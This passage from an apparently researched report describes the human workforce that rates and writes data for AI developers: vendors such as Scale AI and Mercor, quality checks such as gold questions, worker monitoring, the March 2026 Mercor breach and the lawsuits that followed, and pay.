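A developer can avoid the chain of vendors by employing its raters itself. xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok chatbot, did this on a large scale with staff it called AI tutors. Engineers can then explain changes in instructions directly to raters, and no vendor learns what the model is bad at.

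Working directly for a developer doesn't make the job much safer. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, mostly general tutors, because it wanted more specialists. Vendors' workers face a similar risk when a developer's needs change.

The biggest AI companies may be doing more of their data work themselves. Faisal (2026) says so in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, but gives no figures.

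### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Showing a vendor what a model does badly became much riskier in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. Scale was then one of the main suppliers to Meta's competitors. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but stayed on Scale's board. Fortune (2025) reported that he planned to take a few Scale employees with him.

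A developer's data orders reveal a good deal about its plans. A sudden request for thousands of tax problems, for instance, suggests that the model is poor at tax and that the developer means to improve it. Meta's rivals started looking for other suppliers without proof that Scale would pass such information to Meta.

Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million in 2025. Within days of news of the Meta deal, Google was talking to other vendors about taking over the work, according to a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Verdict puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, of which $150 million, about a sixth, came from Google.

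OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. But on June 19, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was winding the work down, though Scale had been only a small supplier to OpenAI. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly looking to reduce their work with Scale.

About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its workforce. It has since put more effort into building AI systems for large companies and government agencies. In July 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. In early December 2026 Scale laid off dozens more people, this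 time from the team that refines models for leading AI developers. Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among that team's customers, so the two companies may not have left completely, or they may have come back.

Losing customers hurt Scale's data business, but it probably wasn't the only reason the company changed direction. Developers were already asking for fewer general labellers and more specialists, so Scale would have had to adapt anyway.

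Meta also used vendors other than the one it half owned. Lindsay's Instagram project went to Mercor a few months after the deal. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor later lost Meta as a customer too, after a data breach.

### Where the workers live and why they do it

Vendors have long sent simpler work to lower-wage countries, particularly those where many people speak English. Workers in Kenya labelled violent and abusive material for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama, earning less than $2 an hour, according to a 2023 Time magazine investigation. Former employees of Scale told the Washington Post the same year that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines were working on Remotasks, a platform Scale owned.

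Mercor's first recruits were Indian software developers, whom it matched with start-ups. Within months of its founding, the company had 100,000 users in 25 countries, so it had many people to recruit from when AI developers came to it for workers.

Venezuelans took up data work in large numbers when their economy collapsed in the late 2010s. Many were educated and had internet connections, and the platforms paid in dollars while the local currency lost value. Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported on these workers in MIT Technology Review in 2022. One woman they interviewed, Oskarina Fuentes, had left Venezuela for Colombia, where she labelled data from home. She had to arrange her days around tasks that arrived unpredictably, much as Katya did later. Fuentes did not work on chatbots, but she faced similar economic pressure.

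China has a large labelling industry. In 2020 the government added "AI trainer" to its official list of occupations, and in 2024 it chose seven cities as bases for data labelling. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational schools were sending students to label data as interns. Some needed an internship to graduate, so they may not have taken the work for the wage.

American professionals who joined more recently often come from fields where work is scarce. Chris, the reality television writer, lost a regular job after the producers began drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Lindsay lost 85% of her design work in a year and blames generative AI. Futurism, citing Wall Street Journal interviews, describes a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor and an automotive journalist who took up the work after a 2024 layoff.

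Journalists are well suited to this work. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* points out that AI companies are looking for editors, people who can judge whether a text is clear and accurate. Recruiting is also easier because jobs are hard to find. In August 2025 the careers site Handshake found that its job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. That same year Handshake began recruiting job seekers to produce AI training data.

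Some people take the work for reasons other than desperation. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms are recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more, and Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. A postgraduate who wrote about the work for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, replied to a mass LinkedIn message partly to see what would happen. A former GlobalLogic worker with a doctorate told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that she had hoped to make the technology more ethical, but that the work was closer to marking a plagiarised school essay.

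These accounts probably overrepresent unhappy professionals in the United States, because they are the easiest for American journalists to reach and have the most reason to talk. Journalists have written much less about, for example, Filipino raters who are content with the job.

### How many people do this work

Nobody has a reliable total. The available figures count different things:

| Group | Figure | Who gives it |
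|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | more than 500,000, in 190 countries | Amazon, in undated product documentation |
| Scale AI's graduates | more than 700,000 | Scale AI |
| People working through Mercor | about 30,000 a week | Mercor |
| AI workers at all of Google's contractors | up to 12,000 | An organiser at the Alphabet Workers Union |
| GlobalLogic's raters for Google | about 1,400 in May 2025 | Fraizer |

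The first two figures are the largest and probably the least useful. Amazon never said how many of its 500,000 workers were still active when the site closed. The 700,000 figure comes from Scale, which has an interest in showing customers how many educated people it can call on, and it doesn't show how many had a paid task last month. Mercor's weekly figure is better in this respect, but it also comes from the company, and it presumably counts someone who worked one hour the same as someone who worked sixty.

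The estimate for Google covers seven to ten contractors. The organiser, Shannon Wait, had worked closely with raters at one of them, GlobalLogic, and Google doesn't publish a number to check the rest against. Vendors' staff numbers don't help either, because most of the people who do the tasks are contractors and aren't counted. Scale, for example, had only about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026.

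Adding the figures together would introduce a further error, because workers commonly sign up with several vendors while they wait for a project and would be counted more than once. Fowler would have counted four times in the spring of 2026, once for each platform.

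## How submitted work is checked

Vendors hire people they have never met, and developers can reject the work they order, so vendors test applicants and check workers' submissions, often more than once. Few vendors publish how they do this for chatbot projects. NVIDIA has described the checks on its own datasets, and Scale AI has published guides to its labelling software, though some are several years old and cover labelling in general.

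### From the entry test to the client

Suppose a project needs a model answer to the tenant's question about the deposit. Anyone applying to write it first has to pass a test. Wang and colleagues report that applicants to HelpSteer, the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, took a training course and completed trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of the customers who commission data work, describes entry requirements and trial tasks like these as "proxies" that customers use to pick out good data and keep out bad workers. Such proxies can mislead, since someone who writes a good trial answer about refunds may know nothing about tenancy law.

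Software can check a worker's answer before a person does. HelpSteer3's raters, for example, had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, a rule that a program can easily enforce. Some projects also set a time limit. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a task expired if the worker exceeded the limit, which might be an hour, and that the worker was then paid nothing for it.

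The answer then goes to a reviewer. Scale AI's *Add Review Levels* lets reviewers on general labelling projects accept, reject or correct the work. In what Scale AI calls its generative pipeline, reviewers can't edit anything, and a rejected task automatically goes back for another attempt. An otherwise good answer could therefore have to be resubmitted in full because of one careless sentence.

A senior reviewer may look at the answer next. HumanSignal, which makes labelling software, says a second review can serve as a final audit or a deciding vote. Without one, a reviewer's mistake goes straight into the finished data, and it can do more harm than a writer's mistake because the reviewer handles many people's work. But Scale AI generally recommended a single round of review, with managers auditing 10 to 20% of tasks, so most answers would reach the client after only one other person had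 read them.

The client can approve the answer, fix a small error in it, or reject it with comments for the vendor, according to Scale AI's *Quality Tab*. An approved answer still might not be used for training, because the developer may filter the data first, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer2.

The consequences of failing a check depend on the terms of the job. Customers on Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay for work they rejected. A worker on an hourly wage may lose no pay that day but can lose the job over a poor record. Scale AI's *Review Labeler Performance* shows managers how to filter workers by speed and by accuracy on test tasks when deciding whom to remove. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company rated people every week with quality-control tasks but didn't train them for the more complicated work. A worker in Texas said that GlobalLogic required raters to be 97%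 accurate with instructions that didn't cover the range of answers they saw each day.

### Why preferences are hard to check

A reviewer can see when a worker has mislabelled a picture, but many preference comparisons have no correct answer. An unexpected choice may reflect carelessness or different taste.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how much this weakens the usual check, in which an expert judges some of the same pairs and counts how often the worker agrees. They assume that a worker judges a fraction η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The chance of agreement is then

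> P(agreement) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how far careful people, including the expert, agree about a typical pair. For a two-way choice about an unmistakable picture, c is 1. A worker who is always careful will then agree with the expert every time, and one who is careful 80% of the time will agree on 90% of the pictures.

If every pair divides careful people 73 to 27, as the tenant's answers did in the earlier example, and the expert is equally likely to side with the majority, c is about 0.21. The always-careful worker then agrees with the expert on 60.6% of pairs and the less careful one on 58.5%. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the expert would have to check nearly 6,000 pairs per worker.

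Real datasets also contain clearer choices. Liu and colleagues examined four and estimate that, for three of them, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per worker, even under very favourable assumptions. If each worker judges 1,000 pairs a week, the company would be paying experts to redo a large part of the work. It could hire the experts as raters instead, but it would then need a way to check their work.

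The developer can't easily tell from the finished model whose work was poor. It trains the model on many people's ratings at once, often mixed with ratings from other models, and then tests the result on dozens of measures. One worker's random clicks slightly weaken the reward model's scores, but nobody could trace the effect to that worker.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing each worker's verdicts with their own earlier ones, so the check doesn't depend on whether other people would agree. The company puts some pairs in the queue twice and counts how often the worker gives the same verdict. If careful judgements match 99% of the time, a worker who is always careful will repeat 99% of verdicts, and one who is careful 80% of the time will repeat about 89%. About 60 repeated pairs are enough to tell these two workers apart with the same 5% risk of error.

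The researchers tested this method on existing preference data and in simulations where careless workers choose at random, but real careless workers may not. Someone who always picks the longer answer takes almost no care and is perfectly consistent. Others may remember their first verdict and repeat it. A careful rater who doesn't know that deposit deadlines vary will also miss the error in the tenant's Answer A both times. The method should catch people who guess, but it may miss these other kinds of poor work.

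### Paying for effort nobody can see

Careful reading is tiring, and a company that can't observe it has to encourage it through pay. Economists call this a *principal–agent problem*, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose effort it cannot see. *How Humans Help LLMs* and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) apply the idea to data work. Shang Liu of Imperial College London is the first author of both.

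In these economic models, the company announces how it will pay, then the worker decides how much care to take. Workers value extra money less the more they already have, so they dislike uncertain pay. Each increase in care takes at least as much effort as the one before. The company looks for the payment scheme that gets it the best data for its money, given that workers will act in their own interest.

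The papers compare two schemes. With a *bonus*, the worker gets a base payment and a fixed extra sum for passing a test made up of n checked items. With *linear pay*, the payment rises steadily with the worker's average score on those items. Either way, the company does worse than it would if it could see effort directly. As n grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to

> 1 / √(n ln n) with a bonus, and 1 / n with linear pay

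Checking 100 items instead of 25 would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size with a bonus, and to 25% with linear pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* also proves that no scheme can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of items checked.

The bonus does worse because workers who know the pass mark have little reason to do much better than pass. As the test becomes more reliable, they can aim closer to the mark, so they still sometimes fail through bad luck. The company has to pay extra to make that risk worth taking.

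This doesn't mean vendors should drop bonuses. The second paper points out that a bonus gives the company clearer control over how careful workers are, because the company can set the standard they must reach. The formulas describe only how fast the loss shrinks, so a vendor can't use them to decide how large a bonus to offer. Neither scheme includes the threat of removal from the project, which probably matters more than a bonus to a worker who needs the job.

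### Gold questions

The test in such a scheme can use *gold questions*, tasks with known answers that the vendor mixes in with ordinary ones. Take a test of ten questions with two choices each and a pass mark of eight. The chance that a worker who is right 90% of the time will pass is

> 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.93

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. This worker fails about 7% of the time, while someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time. The table also includes a worker who answers half the questions as accurately as the first worker and guesses on the rest, and it shows the results for a test four times as long.

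| Worker | Correct answers | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Careful half the time | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| Guessing | 50% | 5% | about 1 in 11,000 |

The short test catches most guessers but passes more than a third of the half-careful workers. If the vendor repeats it weekly, even the careful worker has a 52% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks. A longer test gives fewer wrong results but takes time from ordinary tasks.

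Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because workers can learn to get around a small set. Each question should have an answer that nearly all careful people would give; otherwise, a wrong answer is weak evidence of careless work. It should also look like an ordinary task, since workers who can spot the gold questions may save their effort for those.

To find suitable pairs, the researchers score the unlabelled data with a reward model and keep the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the most confident tenth of the model's choices matched the recorded ones more than 90% of the time. But reward models have biases, such as scoring long or confident answers more highly, and a worker could fail for not sharing them, so the researchers' suggestion that experts make the final selection seems wise.

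In one study, 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, which have known correct answers, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the others. The other half saw the same two pairs with a line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

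People who passed the disguised questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and people who failed them were right on 81.1%. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones better, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 7. But there were only 45 people in each group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

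Gold questions need clear answers, so even carefully chosen ones test workers on easy choices. A rater can pass every one and still judge close comparisons badly, and developers hire experts largely to make those judgments.

### Workers who use AI

If a worker pastes each task into a chatbot, the developer gets a model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for. The worker might still pass all of these tests, because current chatbots do well on clear questions and would often give the same verdict if shown a task again.

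The 2023 Swiss study of Mechanical Turk estimated that 33–46% of workers had used a language model for a text summarisation task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 30–40%, and also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. That figure relies on people admitting it, so the true share may be higher.

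Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in engineering fields that include language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers often miss them. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

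The 44 who had spotted AI-written answers mostly relied on their own impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned a style typical of AI, and the same number mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five used detection software. Some had tried to prevent the problem by warning workers or disabling copy and paste, but workers can ignore a warning or retype the text.

These were mostly academic projects, and vendors may check more strictly. HelpSteer3's raters could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. Mercor also forbids language models. It told Cox that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and drops people from a project as soon as it confirms a violation. Two of the three OpenAI contractors whom Cox interviewed in September 2026 knew of people who had lost their jobs this way. One of the three said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands.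 That is a loose estimate, but some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document, so even a small percentage would be a lot of people.

Contractors who review other people's work for OpenAI have to spot AI-generated work themselves, because their instructions forbid GPTZero and every other AI detector as unreliable. They also can't use Grammarly or AI translation, even to write their comments. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and tasks finished very quickly, and they should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They often post an example in Slack and ask colleagues whether it is AI, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

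A dismissed contractor who admitted using AI told Cox they had “just needed a little boost” and felt no joy in the work. Some workers also give bad ratings on purpose, and the same checks have to catch those ratings.

### Wrongful rejection

The ban on detectors is sensible because someone can lose their job over a false alarm, but reviewers make mistakes too. On a project with 10,000 honest contractors, a check that wrongly accuses 1% would remove 100 people. Employers also encourage some of the warning signs. Raters pressed to meet a time limit will work quickly, and those given strict templates will write alike.

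OpenAI instructs reviewers not to explain why they suspect AI use, because people who know the signs can hide them better. But this leaves a wrongly accused worker with nothing specific to answer. Researchers must also decide how to respond to suspected AI use, on equally uncertain evidence. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 researchers had noticed AI-written answers. Of these, 17 rejected submissions, seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action against anyone.

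Many rejections have nothing to do with AI, and workers often don't learn the reason for those either. Only 14% of respondents to a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity thought their employer had made completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing. One person who had worked on several platforms said it was hard to improve without knowing why a task had failed. The union and the advocacy group recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Still, the accounts are consistent with how the checks work, since a reviewer can reject an answer in seconds but a fair appeal requires someone to read it again.

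A former Outlier worker said that a reviewer with no background in business marked down an answer the worker had written as an expert in the subject. There was an appeal process, but managers often preferred to say that it was "a numbers game" and that the worker should raise the average by doing more good tasks. That advice may help the worker keep the job, but it leaves the reviewer's judgement in place. If the expert was right, the project has discarded a good answer because of the reviewer's mistake.

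Clients also dispute submitted work. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer for Accenture on Google projects, said that since her team began using AI tools, its writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wanted them to prove that its own tool had introduced the errors, so they searched through old versions of the text. The source of an error made little difference, because the writers were supposed to fix the tool's errors before delivery anyway.

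On Mechanical Turk, one unfair rejection could affect a worker's later jobs, because customers used past ratings to decide whom to admit. If a customer requires 95% approval and a worker has had exactly 95 of 100 tasks approved, one more rejection lowers the rate to 94.1% and shuts the worker out. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes one case in which workers' ratings fell so far, through no fault of their own, that they were in effect blacklisted. Amazon told them it couldn't get involved in disputes between workers and customers.

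Platforms can also suspend workers, and 31% of the survey's respondents had been suspended. Krista Pawloski, the Mechanical Turk worker, said that workers never learn the reason. She said platforms justify their silence as a way to stop scammers, but honest workers deserve to know why they are losing their livelihood. Another former Outlier worker received a notice in February about a violation of community guidelines. The worker emailed support and got what looked like an automated reply. The worker then wrote to thank a favourite manager, without expecting any help, and after three months the manager had the suspension lifted. The worker concluded that software had raised the flag for no reason.

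## How workers are monitored and kept to secrecy

Vendors keep records on workers as well as on the answers they submit. An applicant may have to provide identity documents and do a recorded interview. Once the job starts, software on the worker's own computer may log which programs they use and take screenshots.

Mercor is the clearest example of worker monitoring. The maker of its monitoring software has described how Mercor uses it, and a data breach in March 2026 led to lawsuits over what Mercor had collected.

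### What Mercor records

Mercor starts collecting information about workers before it hires them, by recording interviews like Katya's and running background checks. *你可能會是下個目標* reports that a supervisor on a project paying $16 an hour wrote in Slack that Mercor wouldn't actively hire from states with a higher minimum wage. The company evidently knows which state its American workers are in.

Recruits must install monitoring software called Insightful. It timed Chris, the television writer, to the second. If he went a few minutes without typing, it prompted him to say whether he had been working, and Mercor could deduct from his pay any time the program classed as "unproductive". Typing is a poor measure of this job because someone carefully comparing two long answers may not type for several minutes.

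Insightful's *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling*, a customer story that promotes the software, describes how Mercor uses the data. The program looks for activity that no person would produce, such as that of a "mouse jiggler", which keeps the cursor moving while the worker is away. When someone's activity departs from set norms, Mercor's operations and compliance teams get a "red flag" alert. Mercor's engineers have also connected the program to the company's billing and client invoicing systems.

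In this table, "plaintiffs" are people suing Mercor, and their claims are unproven.

| Record | How Mercor gets it | Who can see it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and background check | From the worker and outside checks | Mercor and, plaintiffs allege, its partners | Permission to start work |
| Video interview | AI interviewer and webcam | Mercor and, plaintiffs allege, its clients | An offer or a rejection |
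| Hours and time per task | Insightful's timer | Mercor and its clients | Pay, an invoice, a cap on hours, removal for slowness |
| Keyboard and mouse activity | Insightful | Mercor and its clients | A prompt to the worker, unpaid time, a red flag |
| Programs and websites | Insightful, including private ones, plaintiffs allege | Mercor and, plaintiffs allege, its clients | Unclear |
| Screenshots | Insightful, at random moments, plaintiffs allege | Mercor and, plaintiffs allege, AI companies | Unclear |

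Mercor also uses the data to manage performance. Insightful advertises that it shows how the top 10% of performers work, so managers can get everyone else to copy them.

### Target times

A vendor can enforce a target time without watching anyone by checking the time log for workers who have gone over, and workers who know this keep track of their own time.

Chris sometimes saw people post in Slack that they had exceeded the target time on a tricky task and hoped it would be okay, and the next day they would be gone. He began switching Insightful off while he read the instructions to shorten his recorded time. If he still went over, he turned off the clock and finished the task unpaid.

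Hidden work like this makes the vendor's time records inaccurate. Suppose a rubric has a target of 60 minutes but takes 80. A worker who logs 80 minutes risks removal, so they log 60 and work the other 20 unpaid. If everyone does this, the task appears to take an hour, and a manager may lower the target to 50 minutes. Nearly every Mercor worker interviewed for *你可能會是下個目標* said that time limits shrank as projects went on. Managers have other reasons to cut times, such as a client's budget, but false logs make the cuts look reasonable.

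Some vendors tie pay to targets. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that reviewers might get five minutes to review a three-hour video, and that a reviewer who takes ten minutes is still paid for five. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed.

Workers often can't tell how their times compare with other people's. One contractor on Google projects said this uncertainty led some colleagues to push themselves until they burned out. More than 60% of the survey's respondents escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the time target was too short, and a third did so frequently every week.

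Time pressure also affects the data that developers receive. Andrew Lauzon, one of GlobalLogic's super raters, said in an interview that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, rather than spend an hour researching it. Raters were therefore using Google's AI to check its own output. Other vendors dismiss people for consulting a chatbot.

### Bank accounts and health insurance

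The most serious complaints about Insightful concern what it records outside the job. David Bevvino-Berv, a Mercor contractor who used to work at Goldman Sachs, alleges that it recorded him using his bank account, health-insurance portals and about 240 other applications. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like*, he also alleges that nobody "clearly informed" him it would capture anything beyond his Mercor work.

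How intrusive this was depends on what "captured" means, since a log entry might show only that he opened his bank's website for four minutes, while a screenshot could show his balance.

Another suit, filed in Texas by Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, is about screenshots. As ComplianceHub.Wiki describes the complaint, Insightful took them at random during work sessions and captured personal emails, medical and banking details, and confidential conversations with lawyers. The two women also allege that Mercor sold, licensed or gave this material to AI companies, which they don't name, to train models.

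Recordings of people using computers can be valuable for training. Roytburg (2026) reported in April that Meta was installing software on its American employees' work computers to collect keystrokes, mouse movements and some screenshots for that purpose. This makes the allegation that Mercor did the same with its contractors' screens more plausible, but it isn't evidence that Mercor did so.

### The March 2026 breach

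The hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had added code that steals login details to two versions of the tool, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data.

A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes. It published samples that included what looked like Slack data and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by one of the law firms suing Mercor, lists the alleged contents:

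- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including résumés and Social Security numbers
- about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents
- about 939 gigabytes of source code and data from internal systems

Mercor (2026) said on June 25, after finishing its investigation, that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had found no evidence of fraudulent use. It didn't give a number, but one lawsuit puts the total at more than 40,000 people. That is less than 1% of five million, so both descriptions could be right, but it is more than the roughly 30,000 people who work through Mercor in a typical week.

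Mercor wrote to tell the people affected which of their details the intruder had downloaded. The public copy of the letter leaves that part blank, so it doesn't show whether screenshots were included. Mercor offered 24 months of free credit monitoring, which can alert someone to a loan taken out in their name. ClaimsHero, which is recruiting contractors to bring claims, argues that such monitoring can't fully protect them against deepfakes or the misuse of their faces and voices.

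*AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* (Teiss) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it. Mercor's June statement, however, said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months, though it may not have counted Meta as one. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its value at the time of the breach.

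### The privacy lawsuits

Contractors filed the first suits on April 1, the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. Three weeks later there were at least seven proposed class actions, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026).

Some complaints are mainly about security. Lisa Gill's complaint, summarised in Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, alleges that Mercor didn't encrypt sensitive data, require a second proof of identity at login, limit who could see personal information, or watch for suspicious activity.

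Other claims do not depend on any theft. The suit that Hausfeld helped to file on April 21, *Ananthula v. Mercor*, alleges that Mercor used AI scoring to build profiles of applicants and workers, and that these people had no real way to see, correct or challenge the profiles. The suit relies partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American law that covers background checks. If that claim succeeds, Mercor might have to change how it assesses people, whereas a claim about security alone could end with compensation and better data protection.

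Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it complies with all relevant laws and will "strongly dispute the speculative claims", according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

The compensation could be small. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 that found typical payouts of $1 to $5 per person. For 40,000 people, that would be at most $200,000, a trivial sum for a company worth $20 billion. According to the site, Mercor might have to pay more because the data was so sensitive.

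### Whether vendors need all this

According to the customer story, before Mercor used Insightful it sometimes overbilled clients for hours it had estimated or couldn't verify. Some of its contracts are worth several million dollars a week, so clients have good reason to want accurate hours. A timer linked to each task would largely meet that need without recording that a worker visited a health-insurance website.

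Fraud is harder to stop with a timer alone, because a dishonest worker can leave it running. Insightful says its software saves Mercor up to $9 million a week in payments for work nobody did. That is $300 for each of 30,000 contractors, or about 14 hours a week at the $21 an hour that Mercor first paid Lindsay for tagging videos. Insightful doesn't explain the calculation in its customer story, and the figure seems high. Activity data can still expose a mouse jiggler, but it is much less useful against workers who use AI, because they can do so on a phone. The retail specialist who asked chatbots for help with her prompts turned Insightful off first.

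A vendor also needs to know that the person doing the tasks is the one who passed the interview, not someone borrowing the account. A face check at login would test this directly, while a list of websites visited doesn't identify who was using the computer.

Client confidentiality is a weaker argument for screenshots. They might reveal that a worker had copied a secret prompt into another program, but every screenshot of a task also creates another copy that hackers can steal. It is safer to keep the work on the client's own systems. In its June statement, Mercor credited this arrangement with limiting the damage to customers, many of whom run projects on their own platforms. The arrangement did not protect the contractors' interviews and identity documents.

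Giving workers a separate computer would also keep much of their private life out of the recordings. In 2025 xAI told its tutors to install Hubstaff, another monitoring program, by July 11. xAI said it would monitor websites and applications only during working hours, but tutors also had to allow screenshots. After Business Insider asked xAI for comment, the company said tutors could wait for a company laptop, according to The Daily Beast. The cost of laptops may be why vendors with thousands of short-term contractors prefer to have them use their own machines.

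In 2024, people who worked on Google Help for Accenture won a union contract that bans keystroke and mouse monitoring. This shows that a vendor can work for a major AI developer without such monitoring. Mercor might still need it, because thousands of strangers hired at short notice are much harder to supervise than Accenture's team.

### Code names and confidentiality agreements

Vendors collect a great deal of information about workers but tell them very little. Mercor's projects have code names, and workers who find out which company "the client" is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe the job only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a certain field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of breaking the rules that they replace even the code names in public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe",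 for example.

Developers have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, as the alarm among Meta's rivals at its stake in Scale AI showed. But the agreements make it hard for workers to use their experience to get a better job. A worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the lack of detail "hurts resumes". Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, thinks AI developers benefit from this. In *你可能會是下個目標*, he calls the silence the developers' "pricing power", because raters can't demand what they are worth without proof of what they have done.

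The agreements protect clients' secrets but may leave other companies' secrets less protected. According to White and Beltran's complaint, Mercor made contractors promise not to disclose their other employers' confidential information, while its software could capture that information from their screens. Thitipun Srinarmwong, a plaintiff in the *Ananthula* case, alleges that managers and reviewers encouraged workers to use real data from their firms if they removed the source or changed the data slightly. When Srinarmwong wrote more vaguely to protect confidential information, reviewers allegedly criticised the work as too short.

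Secrecy makes complaining difficult because a worker usually has to describe a task to explain what is wrong with it. Mercor has also restricted where workers can talk. When it moved thousands of people from Lindsay's project to Nova, the lower-paid replacement, it closed all but two of the Slack channels and turned off direct messages. Workers took their complaints to Mercor's forum on Reddit, where company representatives quickly deleted many of them. The workers then set up two forums of their own.

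Workers may not know whether their work is used for something they would object to. One person who had labelled satellite images on Mechanical Turk told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they would love to see the end product and know that it was "not something horrible".

Researchers face the same obstacles. Most workers in *你可能會是下個目標* asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, and a tenth of respondents to the union survey wouldn't name their employer. If workers also can't name the client, outsiders can't tell which developer's projects have the worst deadlines or the most intrusive software. The survey covers only the United States, so it can't show how closely supervisors watch raters in offices in Nairobi or Manila.

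## Pay, unpaid time and the cost to developers

Data workers earn anything from a few US cents per task to more than $100 an hour. The figures are hard to compare because some are what people earned and others come from advertisements or vendors' averages. Income is also hard to estimate from an hourly rate, since most workers earn that rate only when tasks are available.

### From cents to hundreds of dollars

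People who supply pay figures often have a stake in them. For a 2025 report carried by CTV News, the news agency AFP interviewed workers and a labour organiser who are campaigning for better pay. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, repeats figures from the vendor Labelbox, which sells experts' work and gains if customers expect experts to be expensive. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 investigation by The Verge, draws largely on vendors' executives. *I Work in Hollywood* (2026) is a screenwriter's account of 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months.

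| Work | Place or vendor, and date | Pay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling data for five platforms | Colombia, 2025 | 5 to 25 cents a task | One worker's earnings | CTV News |
| Labelling violent and abusive material for OpenAI | Kenya, reported in 2023 | Less than $2 an hour | Wages | Time magazine |
| Rating search results | Telus, United States, 2025 | $12 to $14 an hour | Wages, according to a worker | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
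| Rating and writing chatbot answers | Surge AI, 2025 | About $30 an hour | Typical rate | *Feeding the machine* |
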